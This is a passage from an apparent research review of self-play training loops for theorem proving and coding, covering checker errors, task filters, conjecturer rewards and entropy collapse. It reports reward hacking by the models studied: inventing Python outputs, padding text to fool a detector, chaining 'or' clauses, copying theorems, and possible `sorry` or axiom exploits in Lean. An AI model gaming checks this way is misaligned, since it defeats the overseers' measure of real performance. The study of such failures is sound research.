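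Reversing all the marks in a group reverses what the model learns from it. At 20% noise, four groups in five push the model in the right direction and one in the wrong direction, so on average it still moves the right way, at 60% of the normal strength. But this doesn't establish a safe error rate. The test had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty at 20% noise allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points. Plesner and colleagues also drew new noise each time a problem came up, so the model had no consistent error to exploit.

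A real checker often makes the same mistake every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how much this matters by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models got about 20% of these right at first and about 90% after training with an exact checker. When the checker made moderate numbers of random errors, training took longer but ended at a similar level. The researchers then built in specific faults:

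- One checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly everything the model wrote, and improvement stopped.
- Another accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word and still did most of the arithmetic properly, so its accuracy rose but levelled off too low.
- A third accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell almost to zero. The model learned to write something resembling Python code and then invent the output. For the sum above it gave −33.054, although the answer is 79.637.

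Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two words to the habits that accompanied them. Answers that began with "Certainly" tended to contain sound reasoning, whereas answers that imitated code did not. Training reinforced the whole habit along with the word.

The false-acceptance rate *f* in the contamination formula describes a checker facing a particular model. It can rise as the model changes, so measuring it before training is not enough. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near-misses the checker accepted by keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

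Rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, including the correct ones. One model learned to answer in Chinese, another padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector, and both went on to improve. This is reassuring for formal mathematics, where a time limit may cause the software to reject a correct proof. The most important property of an exact checker is that it never accepts a wrong proof.

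Runs that would otherwise have levelled off mostly recovered when the researchers used the exact checker at every tenth step, but those that would have collapsed needed it at every second step.

Naturally occurring faults may be milder than these artificial ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined test suites that were weak to begin with and found that wrong answers did not become more common in any of three model families. But in one run, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, mostly in tasks that code analysis could have predicted. The average error rate did not show this.

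In *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) makes the much stronger claim that proof checkers remove the noise from marking and so make formal mathematics a "natural ignition domain for recursive self-improvement". His proof starts from the premise that a proof checker always gives the same verdict on the same proof, so the score for a fixed proof has zero variance. That is true, but it is equally true of the checker that accepts any answer containing "python". To protect a loop, the verdicts have to be correct as well as consistent, and Chojecki's variance result does not distinguish between the two properties. In his argument, further improvement also depends on how well the model explores and whether its updates point in a useful direction, and a checker guarantees neither.

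### Checking the tasks as well as the answers

In a self-play loop the model writes the tasks too, so bad tasks can do as much harm as bad marking. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a loop for programming in which a code executor, a program that runs other programs, guards against both. One model acts as proposer and solver. Each task comes from a program, an input and the output the program gives for it, and the solver has to supply one of the three:

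- the output, given the program and the input;
- an input that leads to the given output;
- a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

Before a task enters the training data, the executor runs the proposed program. The program must finish without an error, return something, use no software packages from a list of risky ones, and give the same output on two runs. The executor then supplies the correct output and later marks the solver's answers. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, much as in the conjecture-proving loops.

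The loop needed only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on the combined average of coding and mathematics tests. Its final score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model compared, which had trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more. These results show that a self-play loop can work without a proof checker if running the code shows whether an answer is correct.

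But the executor is only partly exact. When a program always gives the same output, running it settles the first two kinds of task. The executor checks for this by running the program twice, which isn't proof. A program that prints a random number from 1 to 100 will match its first output one time in 100 and pass. In the third kind of task, a wrong program may pass because it happens to fit the few pairs the executor tries.

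*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two safeguards in a similar loop, in which the solver had to predict the output of a Python program. The researchers tested the effects of removing the filter that keeps bad tasks out of the training data, and of changing how the loop marks the solver's answers. In some runs, the loop marked each answer against the true output. In others, the solver gave 16 answers, and each answer's score was the share of the 16 that matched it. Loops that have no true checker often rely on this kind of agreement. The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, where every program that runs outputs exactly one whole number.

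The table shows the final accuracy. Ranges combine runs that differed only in how the proposer earned its reward.

| Task filter | Marking of answers | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | True output | under 0.01 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | under 0.01 | 0.18–0.38 |

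Every run improved with the filter on, even when the solver was never told whether its answers were true. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed, even when the answers were marked accurately. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data determines whether self-play is stable and that better rewards cannot replace filtering.

When the solver is marked on whether its answers agree with each other, it can get full marks by giving the same answer every time, whatever the task. Without the filter, it collapsed into doing this within about 200 steps, scoring nearly perfectly on agreement but getting almost no answers right. Collapse came even sooner when the proposer's own reward used the true outputs. Pu and colleagues think this is because such a proposer writes clean, well-formed tasks, on which the solver's answers converge most easily.

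Under true marking, the tasks caused the trouble, because the proposer began to write programs whose output varies from run to run. For example, Python can print the elements of a set in a different order each time. Such a task has no single right answer, so even true marking teaches the solver nothing.

The results from the artificial language limit this conclusion. Programs in that language cannot be ambiguous, and runs whose answers were checked against the truth stayed close to their starting accuracy without a filter. So the filter is decisive when tasks can lack a definite answer or when answers are not checked this way.

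In a conjecture-proving loop, Lean both filters the tasks and checks the answers. It rejects any statement that is not well formed, and a well-formed statement has a fixed meaning. False statements can still be well formed, but Lean never accepts a proof of one as long as the axioms are consistent, so such statements add no proofs to the training data.

### Why a live loop seems to tolerate less noise

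Pu and colleagues also weakened the filter gradually. Their noise variable, ε, is the chance that a task that failed the execution check still enters the training data, so the filter is strict at ε = 0 and off at ε = 1. They tried seven values of ε and measured accuracy both on the task the solver was training for and on a mixture of tests.

Accuracy on the training task was 0.674 with the strict filter and 0.651 at ε = 0.20, but it fell to 0.004 at ε = 0.40. The mixed score did not reflect this failure. It started at 0.316, was slightly higher at ε = 0.40 (0.329), and fell below its starting value only at ε = 0.70 (0.305). The second "collapse" is thus a small decline in an average that includes easier and less closely related tasks. The earliest warning was in the training data, where the gap between the solver's agreement score and its true accuracy had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44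 at ε = 0.05, while the test scores had hardly changed.

These thresholds seem to conflict with the studies on fixed tasks. Pu and colleagues cite Plesner and colleagues' finding that training can tolerate up to 15% wrong labels, and Rad's theoretical claim that any *J* above zero is enough. They calculate *J* as 1 − ε, which is still 0.6 when accuracy on the training task collapses. They attribute the difference to feedback, because a bad label in a fixed dataset affects one problem, while a bad task in a live loop also changes what the proposer writes next, which can bring in more bad tasks.

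That mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Rad's *J* describes how reliably a checker marks answers, while ε describes which tasks get in, so a value of 0.6 means different things for each. ε also differs from the share of bad tasks in the data, which we can calculate by replacing *f* with ε in the contamination formula and letting *p* be the share of proposed tasks that are valid. At ε = 0.40, bad tasks make up 29% of the data if half of the proposals are valid, but 78% if only one in ten is.

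More importantly, the runs with a gradually weakened filter used only agreement marking, so nothing compared the solver's answers with the true outputs. The fixed-task studies, by contrast, kept a signal that usually pointed towards the truth. To test whether the feedback itself lowers the tolerance for noise, researchers would have to repeat these runs with true marking.

The evidence is consistent if we distinguish errors that reinforce themselves from errors that don't. Training can tolerate many random errors on fixed tasks because they don't reinforce themselves. But if a model can learn to trigger an error, training reinforces it, even on fixed tasks and even if the error is rare at first. In a live loop, the proposer can also learn to supply tasks on which such errors are common. An exact proof checker prevents these errors, so nobody has to estimate how much error a particular loop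 could tolerate.

### Taking formal verification away

The most direct test of removing an exact checker also comes from programming. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced unit tests with Verus, a tool that proves properties of programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a specification of the permitted inputs and the conditions the output must satisfy. The solver writes a program and any proof hints Verus needs. If Verus accepts the result, the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas unit tests check only the inputs chosen for them.

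The loop starts from 274 specifications from human-written problems. In each round, the solver attempts each specification ten times, and Wilf and colleagues retrain the original model on the accepted solutions. The proposer then sees examples labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible by the solver's pass rate, and writes new specifications at each level.

They also ran a version that ignored Verus's verdicts and trained the solver on all of its own output. The table compares the percentage of problems each version solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. The last column shows expert iteration, which uses the verifier but no new specifications.

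| Test set | With verification | Without verification | Expert iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting problems | 65.6 | 31.8 | 34.5 |
| MBPP (new problems) | 25.3 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| HumanEval (new problems) | 16.2 | 7.8 | 11.0 |

Without verification, the solver lost more than half of its score on every test. It scored about the same as expert iteration or lower, so the self-made tasks had become useless or slightly harmful.

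The design suggests two reasons why the model trained without checking did not collapse, however. Training on everything a model writes favours neither correct answers nor any particular kind of wrong answer. Wilf and colleagues also restart from the original model in every round, so damage from earlier rounds cannot build up in the model itself. The experiment compares exact checking only with no checking, so it does not show how much of the gain a good set of unit tests would have preserved.

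Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it cannot find the proof, so Wilf and colleagues train only on accepted solutions and do not penalise rejected ones. The contamination formula assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer. But if *f* is zero, no accepted answer is wrong, no matter how many correct ones the checker rejects.

### What exactness leaves open

An exact checker tests a proof against the statement as written, which may differ from what its writer intended. In Wilf and colleagues' example of a sorting program, the specification requires the output to be in order. If that were the only requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

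Formal mathematics has the same problem. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. Someone who translates a textbook claim without allowing for this may turn a true statement into a false one. Other translation mistakes seem to have done the same to many of the unprovable statements in STP's dataset. A false statement at least cannot be proved. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. For example, if the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. The proof checker will rightly accept the proof, and the loop will count the problem as solved.

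This matters most for target problems, because people care about what those mean. A statement that a conjecturer invents for practice usually has no prior intended meaning to match, but contradictory assumptions can still make it a bad exercise. If the prover finds the contradiction only occasionally, the statement has a low but positive pass rate and looks like a good hard problem, though it mainly trains the prover to look for contradictions.

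An accepted proof also does not show that the statement was worth proving. A system can keep drifting towards correct but useless mathematics, such as Minimo's long-winded version of *e* = *e*, even when every proof is valid.

Finally, the checker is itself software and can contain mistakes, even though developers keep the kernel of a system like Lean small so that others can inspect it. The software around the kernel can also accept proofs it shouldn't. For example, Lean lets users mark an unfinished proof with `sorry` and gives only a warning, so a training program that looks only for errors would count the proof as complete. A proof might also introduce an extra axiom that makes the theorem trivial.

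A person might never come across such a gap in the checker, but STP made 241 million proof attempts, and the training loop rewards any proof the checker accepts. The risk is greatest for false or very hard statements, because the model finds no valid proof that could be rewarded instead of the exploit. Formal proofs are easier to audit than most other training data. Researchers can keep every accepted proof, list the axioms it uses and run it through another, independently written checker. If they discover a fault years later, they can find the affected proofs and retrain without them.

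## Why do the loops stall even though every accepted proof is correct?

How much the prover gains from a correct proof depends on whether the proof helps with problems the prover cannot yet solve, and a proof checker does not test for that. Bailey and colleagues argue that over a long run the conjecturer learns to write statements that earn a high reward but are useless for training, so the loop plateaus. They studied this by running their own loop, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), for about 200 rounds, then running versions with parts removed or changed to see which failures returned.

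### A loop with a judge

In SGS, a prover attempts the problems, a conjecturer writes new ones, and a third model, the Guide, scores each conjecture for quality. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. The prover and the conjecturer keep learning during the run, while the Guide stays fixed.

The aim is to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target problems, which range from school to undergraduate level. The problems come from a large collection that software had translated into Lean, so Bailey and colleagues first had to look for faulty translations. They dropped every statement whose negation another prover could prove, along with problems that existing provers solved easily. They then drew 5,000 of the rest at random and removed those that GPT-5 mini flagged as impossible to prove, about a third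 of them.

In each round, the prover attempts every target eight times. For each target it has never solved, the conjecturer writes one simpler, related statement, which the prover also attempts eight times. The prover then trains on the accepted proofs, except those of problems it solved in more than half of its attempts.

The conjecturer's reward is a difficulty score, which is highest for statements the prover proves only rarely, multiplied by the Guide's score. The Guide rates the conjecture's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also records redundancy, which is 1 if the conjecture contains assumptions it does not need and 0 otherwise. The ratings combine as

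Guide score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Suppose a conjecture would directly help to prove its target (relevance 4), has a simple conclusion and makes no needless assumptions. Its Guide score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. With a difficulty score of 7/8, the reward is about 6.1. A conjecture whose conclusion strings together several unrelated alternatives should get nothing, however hard it is.

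Bailey and colleagues developed this rubric by trial and error. They did a long test run, read the conjectures, and told the Guide to penalize the flaws they found.

### How far SGS got

A run has to end at some point, often while the loop is still improving. To estimate where each loop was heading, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to its cumulative solve rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

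C is the number of outputs generated so far, a proxy for compute, and R₀ is the solve rate at the start. B controls how quickly the curve approaches its limit. When C equals M, the solve rate is halfway from R₀ to A. As C grows without limit, M/C shrinks to zero and the solve rate approaches the asymptote, A. So A is a forecast of the share of targets the loop would solve if it ran forever.

SGS has a fitted asymptote of 67.1%. The baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the same model practises on the same targets without a conjecturer. To make this baseline strong, Bailey and colleagues tuned three training methods and kept the best.

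The SGS paper describes SGS's asymptote as 7% higher than the baseline's, which could mean seven percentage points or a ratio of 1.07. The paper's other figures fit percentage points better. The baseline solved all but 1,346 of the targets, or 59.5%. SGS solved almost 10% of those 1,346, so its total was at most 63.5%, even if it also solved everything the baseline did. Given SGS's asymptote of 67.1%, a seven-point gain puts the baseline's asymptote at 60.1%, just above what it had already reached, while a ratio of 1.07 puts it at 62.7%. SGS passed the baseline's asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds, and more than 100 rounds later it had still solved at most 63.5% of the targets, so it is unlikely to have passed 62.7% that early.

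At most four points of SGS's seven-point lead were measured, and the rest is extrapolated. The measured lead compares SGS after 8 million generations with the baseline after 4 million. Running the baseline longer would probably not have helped it much, though, because its curve was almost flat.

Bailey and colleagues also report results separately for the 1,346 problems, which they chose because the baseline never solved them. SGS solves nearly 10% of these, while the baseline's score is 0% because of how the problems were chosen. Proof attempts are random, so a second baseline run would probably solve some of the 1,346 and miss some that the first run solved. A fair test would use one baseline run to select the problems and another to measure the baseline's success on them. SGS did solve roughly 130 extra problems, but we can't tell how many of them the baseline could also have solved.

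After 6.3 million generations, SGS had solved more of the target problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a version of the model almost 100 times larger, did at pass@4. The larger model made only four attempts per problem, or about 13,000 in total, while SGS trained on the targets and got credit for each one it had ever solved. The result shows that long, targeted practice can make up for a model's small size on a fixed list of problems, but not that the small model became the better prover in general.

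Comparing SGS with Dong and Ma's STP, another conjecture-proving loop, is more informative. When Bailey and colleagues ran STP on the same targets, SGS overtook it after about 1 million generations and stayed ahead.

The fitted asymptote of 67.1% is a predicted plateau that would leave about a third of the targets unsolved. We should not read too much into the exact figure. The formula always levels off somewhere, so fitting it can suggest where a ceiling lies but cannot establish that there is one. Still, nothing in these results suggests that SGS would keep improving indefinitely.

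### Correct, difficult and useless

The version of SGS that failed most completely had neither target problems nor a Guide. Its conjecturer received a fixed request for a non-trivial theorem from a random area of mathematics and was rewarded only for difficulty. It produced many statements that were provable but hard for the prover, yet the loop solved no more targets than the baseline, which had no conjectures to practise on.

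A low but positive pass rate is not enough to identify a good exercise. It means that the prover has something to learn from a statement, but the lesson may not help with anything else. STP's reweighting and elegance filter partly protect against this. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar et al., 2026) finds the same problem in self-play for programming, where many hard problems are uninformative. It too steers its task generator with real problems that the model finds very hard.

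When Bailey and colleagues restored the target problems but left out the Guide, the loop did much better than the baseline, though its conjectures still deteriorated. After about 4 million generations, most conjectures had conclusions made of several clauses joined by "or". They report the share as over 80% in one part of the paper and near 100% in another, compared with less than 10% among the targets. The conclusions also grew to almost ten times the length of those in the targets.

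A conjecturer rewarded for difficulty can make a provable statement harder by using "or" to add other claims to it. "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is true, so adding parts never makes a provable statement unprovable, but the prover now has to work out which part to prove. For example, a conjecturer could combine the trivial fact that *x*² ≥ 0 with unrelated claims about other quantities and get a statement the prover often fails on. The proofs that succeed are correct, but the prover mostly learns from them how to search through irrelevant claims.

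For example, two versions of SGS started from the same unsolved problem about the sides of a triangle. Late in the run, the full version wrote a related problem that assumed an order for the side lengths, an assumption that a proof of the original problem would need when it splits into cases. The version without the Guide wrote a convoluted chain of alternatives.

Pu and colleagues' unfiltered proposer drifted towards ambiguous tasks in Python. Lean rules out such tasks, but the drift towards "or" clauses still happened, among statements that were all true and provable.

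As its conjectures got worse, the version without the Guide produced far more problems suitable for training than the full version did. Someone who tracked only the number of accepted proofs, or the conjecturer's reward, would have thought the loop was speeding up. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in programming, between reward and an estimate of how much learnable structure the tasks contain. On tasks where the solver had to infer a program's input, its reward rose from 0.15 to 0.57 between the first two rounds, while the estimate rose by only about 1%.

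The fitted asymptote is 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the SGS curve to random halves of its data, the asymptote had a standard deviation of 1.1%. It also fell by 1.6% when they left out the last 30% of the run. If the other curve is equally uncertain, the difference between the two asymptotes is about as large as the margin of error. Refitting one run also doesn't show how much a second run would differ. The measured solve rates are better evidence that the Guide helped, since SGS was ahead of the version without it throughout training.

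On these estimates, the Guide accounts for less than a quarter of the seven-point gain over the baseline. Most of the gain comes from training a conjecturer to write stepping stones towards particular unsolved problems. The Guide's effect on the quality of the conjectures is much clearer than its effect on the number of targets solved. The difference in targets solved might grow in a longer run, though, because the collapse began about halfway through.

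### Running out of exercises and running out of variety

One way to keep training from corrupting the conjecturer is not to train it. According to Bailey and colleagues, AlphaProof does this when a fixed version of Google's Gemini model writes variants of a hard problem for it to practise on. They tried this with SGS by freezing the conjecturer and training only the prover. This version beat the baseline but did worse than the version without the Guide, even though that version's conjecturer had collapsed into chains of "or" clauses.

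Freezing the conjecturer prevents it from learning to exploit its reward, but it then keeps writing statements of the same general kind and difficulty. As the prover improves, more of these statements become easy for it, so each round yields fewer useful exercises. Once those run out, the loop becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets.

The prover can also cause a stall by losing its randomness. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol, and entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. Entropy is high when the model might continue in many ways and zero when it would always write the same thing. Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy, even with a perfect checker, because it makes successful outputs more likely and all others less likely.

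For a prover working alone, low entropy means fewer chances of stumbling on a new kind of proof. In a conjecture-proving loop it also removes the conjecturer's reward. If *q* is the probability that one attempt at a conjecture succeeds, the probability of seeing both successes and failures among eight independent attempts is

1 − *q*⁸ − (1 − *q*)⁸

If a prover solves a problem with probability *q*, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% at *q* = 0.5, 8% at 0.01 or 0.99, and below 1% at 0.001 or 0.999. A prover that always writes the same proof for a problem succeeds every time or never. In both cases the conjecturer's reward is zero, so it gets no signal for writing better problems.

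Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained SGS's prover with CISPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each attempt against the average for its group. The prover's entropy fell quickly, its pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the conjecturer stopped learning. The loop had essentially the same asymptote as CISPO without a conjecturer. With the usual SGS method, which ignores problems the prover already solves more than half the time, entropy stayed stable. They think the conjectures also help keep it stable by continually giving the prover varied problems. If so, each model helps keep the other's training stable while the loop is working, and a failure in one can spread to the other.

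Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that entropy also falls outside Lean, in the programming loop from *Absolute Zero*. A model with 3 billion parameters kept more of its entropy when they left the proposer role untrained, probably because training one model in both roles doubles the pressure on it. Together with the SGS results, this suggests that freezing the task generator may preserve variety but lets the solver use up the tasks. Bailey and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the prover directly for keeping its entropy up, or penalising it for moving too far from its base model.

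### A different reward and a different shortcut

Bailey and colleagues published the target problems and a script for each version of SGS, so others can repeat the runs. *CompassPlay* (September 2026) used the same 3,323 targets and the same base model to test a different reward for the conjecturer. Its conjecturer starts from targets that the prover has already solved, so it is not a replication of SGS.

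The reward in *CompassPlay* depends on gradients. A gradient is the list of small parameter changes that training on a given proof would make. Write *g* for the gradient from the proofs of a new conjecture and *h* for the gradient from the proof of the solved theorem it started from. The conjecturer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = (*g* · *h*) / (|*g*| |*h*|)

This measure equals 1 when both exercises would change the model in exactly the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. The idea is that two equally hard exercises can train different skills, and their gradients show which skills each one trains.

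The conjecturer soon learned a shortcut, which was to copy the original theorem. A copy has almost the same gradient as the theorem and is certain to be provable, because the prover has already proved the theorem. By round 39, 77.5% of the eligible conjectures were the original theorem with only names and spacing changed. By round 75, 96% overlapped heavily with it. SGS is less exposed to this shortcut because a copy of an unsolved target will usually have a pass rate of zero.

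Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original brought copying below 0.5% later in the run. The corrected version solved 2,031 targets in 150 rounds, while the version rewarded for difficulty alone solved 2,010. With one run of each, a difference of 21 problems could easily be chance. The speedup is a stronger result, since the corrected version reached 2,010 after 93 rounds, with 40% less computing time. The experiment also tested SGS's own reward, but *CompassPlay* gives no final count for that version, so the evidence for the Guide's value still comes from Bailey and colleagues' runs.

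The table shows the final counts for all four runs. The set-ups differ too much to rank the runs, but the counts fall within a narrow range.

| Run | Length | Targets solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no conjecturer (Bailey and colleagues) | 4 million generations | 1,977 | 59.5% |
| SGS (Bailey and colleagues) | 8 million generations | at most 2,111 | at most 63.5% |
| Difficulty reward (*CompassPlay*) | 150 rounds | 2,010 | 60.5% |
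| Corrected gradient reward (*CompassPlay*) | 150 rounds | 2,031 | 61.1% |

One explanation is that all these loops run into much the same limit, whatever reward the conjecturer gets. Another is that many of the remaining targets have no proof. Bailey and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to screen for unprovable statements, but it could not identify them reliably, and they kept the uncertain ones. Dong and Ma found many unprovable statements when they audited a similar dataset. If even half of the remaining targets are unprovable, a solve rate of 67% would be a much smaller failure than it appears. Checking a random sample of the unsolved targets by hand would help settle this.

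### The judge can be wrong too

The proof checker rejects false proofs, but something else has to filter out useless tasks. In SGS, this is done by the Guide, a language model that scores tasks using a rubric that people wrote. Its scores are judgements, because there is no exact way to tell whether a lemma is "very useful" for a theorem nobody has proved. The conjecturer trains against these scores for about 200 rounds, so it has many chances to exploit the Guide's mistakes.

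The Guide's average score started high and stayed high, which could mean that the conjectures were good or that the model generating them had learned to produce ones the Guide overrated. Bailey and colleagues' counts of "or" clauses and measurements of length rule out the collapse they already knew about, but are less informative about other failures because the rubric was written to penalise complicated conclusions. The number of targets solved is a better test because it depends on the proof checker, not on the Guide.

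A fallible judge is less dangerous in SGS than in a loop where the judge grades the answers. If the Guide overrates a conjecture, the prover wastes time on a pointless exercise, but it still trains only on valid proofs. The loop then improves more slowly or plateaus earlier.

Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone will change as the prover improves. They propose training the Guide to favour conjectures that are soon followed by a solution to their target. Some of their data fits this idea. For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the prover trained on more of a target's conjectures as it came closer to solving the target. But the same pattern would appear if the prover were getting better at that kind of problem for other reasons. A Guide trained this way could therefore favour conjectures that happened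 to come shortly before a solution but didn't help produce it.

Chen and Li propose replacing taste with a measure of diversity. In their network of theorems, two provers may each have proved six theorems, but one prover's six may sit close together while the other's are spread across separate regions. The second prover has more unproved theorems within a few steps of those it has proved, so Chen and Li want the conjecturer to choose exercises that make this number as large as possible. They would use another trained model to estimate which theorems are close to each other, and the proof checker would not catch that model's errors either.

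## Can a loop reach mathematics that its base model could not?

If loops with different rewards level off at similar solve rates, the base model they start from may be what limits them. Several research groups argue that training on checked answers only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. On this view, a trained prover can find in one attempt a proof that the base model would have needed a thousand attempts to find, but it still cannot prove a theorem that the base model would never prove.

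### Reliability and reach

Researchers test this claim with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* independent attempts. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The score measures reliability at *k* = 1, but at very large *k* it comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

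Suppose a test has two problems, and on each attempt the base model has a 20% chance of solving the first and a 0.1% chance of solving the second. Training raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), the trained model scores 45% on average and the base model about 10%. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in 2025 for models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

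Chae, Alam and Rastogi ran the same test on self-play in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They compared two models from Absolute Zero, the programming loop with a code executor, with their base models. On both Python problems and AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the self-play models did better at small *k* and the base models at large *k*, though the difference at large *k* was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that the variety of self-made tasks preserved more of the base model's range than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

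So the experiment does not show that self-play narrowed what the models could do, and it gives no sign that self-play widened it. It covers only one loop and two fairly small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Chae and colleagues still conclude that the base model bounds self-play, relying on a theoretical argument as well as the data.

### The support argument

The argument comes from Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*. For a problem *x*, write *q*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the base model gives the answer *y*. The model's support is the set of correct answers with a probability above zero. The argument then runs as follows:

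1. Training uses answers that the current model writes, and at the start the current model is the base model.
2. A correct answer can earn a reward only if the model writes it.
3. If *q*(*y* | *x*) = 0, the model never writes *y*, so no reward ever raises its probability. The same is true after every later update.
4. The trained model's support therefore lies inside the base model's. If the base model has no chance of solving a problem, the trained model has none either, however many attempts it makes.

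Wu and colleagues also work out what an ideal update would do if nothing held the model close to its starting point. It would drop every wrong answer and rescale the correct ones:

π(*y* | *x*) = *q*(*y* | *x*) / (sum of *q*(*y*′ | *x*) over all correct answers *y*′)

If the base model writes one correct proof with probability 0.0009 and another with probability 0.0001, the ideal update raises these to 0.9 and 0.1. The model now succeeds every time instead of once in 1,000 attempts, but it can't write any proof that the base model couldn't, and the first proof is still nine times as likely as the second.

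To apply this to self-play, Chae and colleagues treat the proposer and the solver separately. The proposer changes which tasks the solver sees, but this makes no difference in their proof, because on any given task the solver only reweights answers it could already write.

### Does the argument bind in practice?

The theorem's proof depends on probabilities of exactly zero, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge are rare. A language model computes its probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every possible next symbol a probability above zero. Every string, including every correct proof, is therefore in the model's support, so the theorem doesn't rule any of them out.

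They replace it with a claim about answers too rare to turn up in training, such as those with a probability below 0.0001. Their new theorem limits how likely such an answer can become after one update. Let δ be the permitted distance between the trained model and the base model, measured by KL divergence. Even with no deliberate exploration and the most favourable values for everything else, the limit is no lower than √(2δ). If δ is 0.01, an answer that was almost impossible could still reach a probability of 14%. The limit can fall below 0.0001 only if δ is smaller than five billionths. So the theorem allows a large expansion unless training hardly changes the model.

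In Chae and colleagues' version for self-play, one update can multiply the total probability of rare answers by at most a constant. But a run has many updates. If the constant were 1.1, 200 updates could multiply this probability by almost 200 million.

The proofs also assume that the model learns each problem in isolation. A neural network uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on one statement can make a proof of another more likely, even if the model has never written that proof. A conjecturer is useful because of this effect.

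Suppose a proof needs ten unusual steps, each of which the prover takes with probability 1%. The chance of taking all ten is 10⁻²⁰, so even STP's 241 million attempts would have had about one chance in 400 billion of finding the proof. Now suppose the conjecturer writes one exercise for each step. The prover solves each exercise about once in 100 attempts, so a few thousand attempts provide examples of all ten steps. If training then raises each step's probability to 90%, the prover will complete the whole proof 35% of the time. This calculation generously assumes that the conjecturer can find exercises that isolate the steps and that the prover will use what it learned from them in the harder proof.

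Some simpler self-training methods work in this gradual way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) describes a model that practised addition on longer and longer numbers. It attempted sums one digit longer than those it had learned, took a majority vote among its answers, and trained on the results. It could manage the extra digit only when it reasoned step by step, and generalised poorly when it had to answer directly.

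The process also needs some success at the start. *STaR* (2022), which trained models on their own worked solutions, reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could not improve this way even in arithmetic.

The exercises that help most may not teach new techniques. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examined 100 hard competition problems and, for each, the intermediate problem that helped a solver most. These were usually the original problem with smaller numbers or an extra restriction, and very few taught the solver a mathematical trick it needed. Easier versions can still reveal a pattern, but this finding suggests that a conjecturer may not supply an idea the solver lacks.

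Chae and colleagues list other ways around the support argument: deliberate exploration, training data from another source, and a change to the base model or its tools. Minimo's hindsight relabelling is arguably another, because it trains the model on proofs of goals it was not pursuing. A growing library of lemmas counts as a change to the tools.

### Thousands of attempts per question

Wu and colleagues checked which questions models became able to solve, and which they could no longer solve, after reinforcement learning on given problems without a conjecturer. The table shows results for three of these models on the same 1,547 mathematics questions.

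| Trained model | Attempts per question | Solved by both | Trained model only | Base model only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 | 1,406 | 2 | 34 | 105 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 4,096 | 1,425 | 5 | 15 | 102 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 256 | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains in the combined results for every model tested. The gap for OLMo could be chance, but another model's 2 gains against 34 losses could not, although 31 of those losses came from a single set of Olympiad problems. Longer training can make the balance worse. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had gained 13 Olympiad problems and lost 22 after 30 steps, but had gained 5 and lost 61 after 300 steps.

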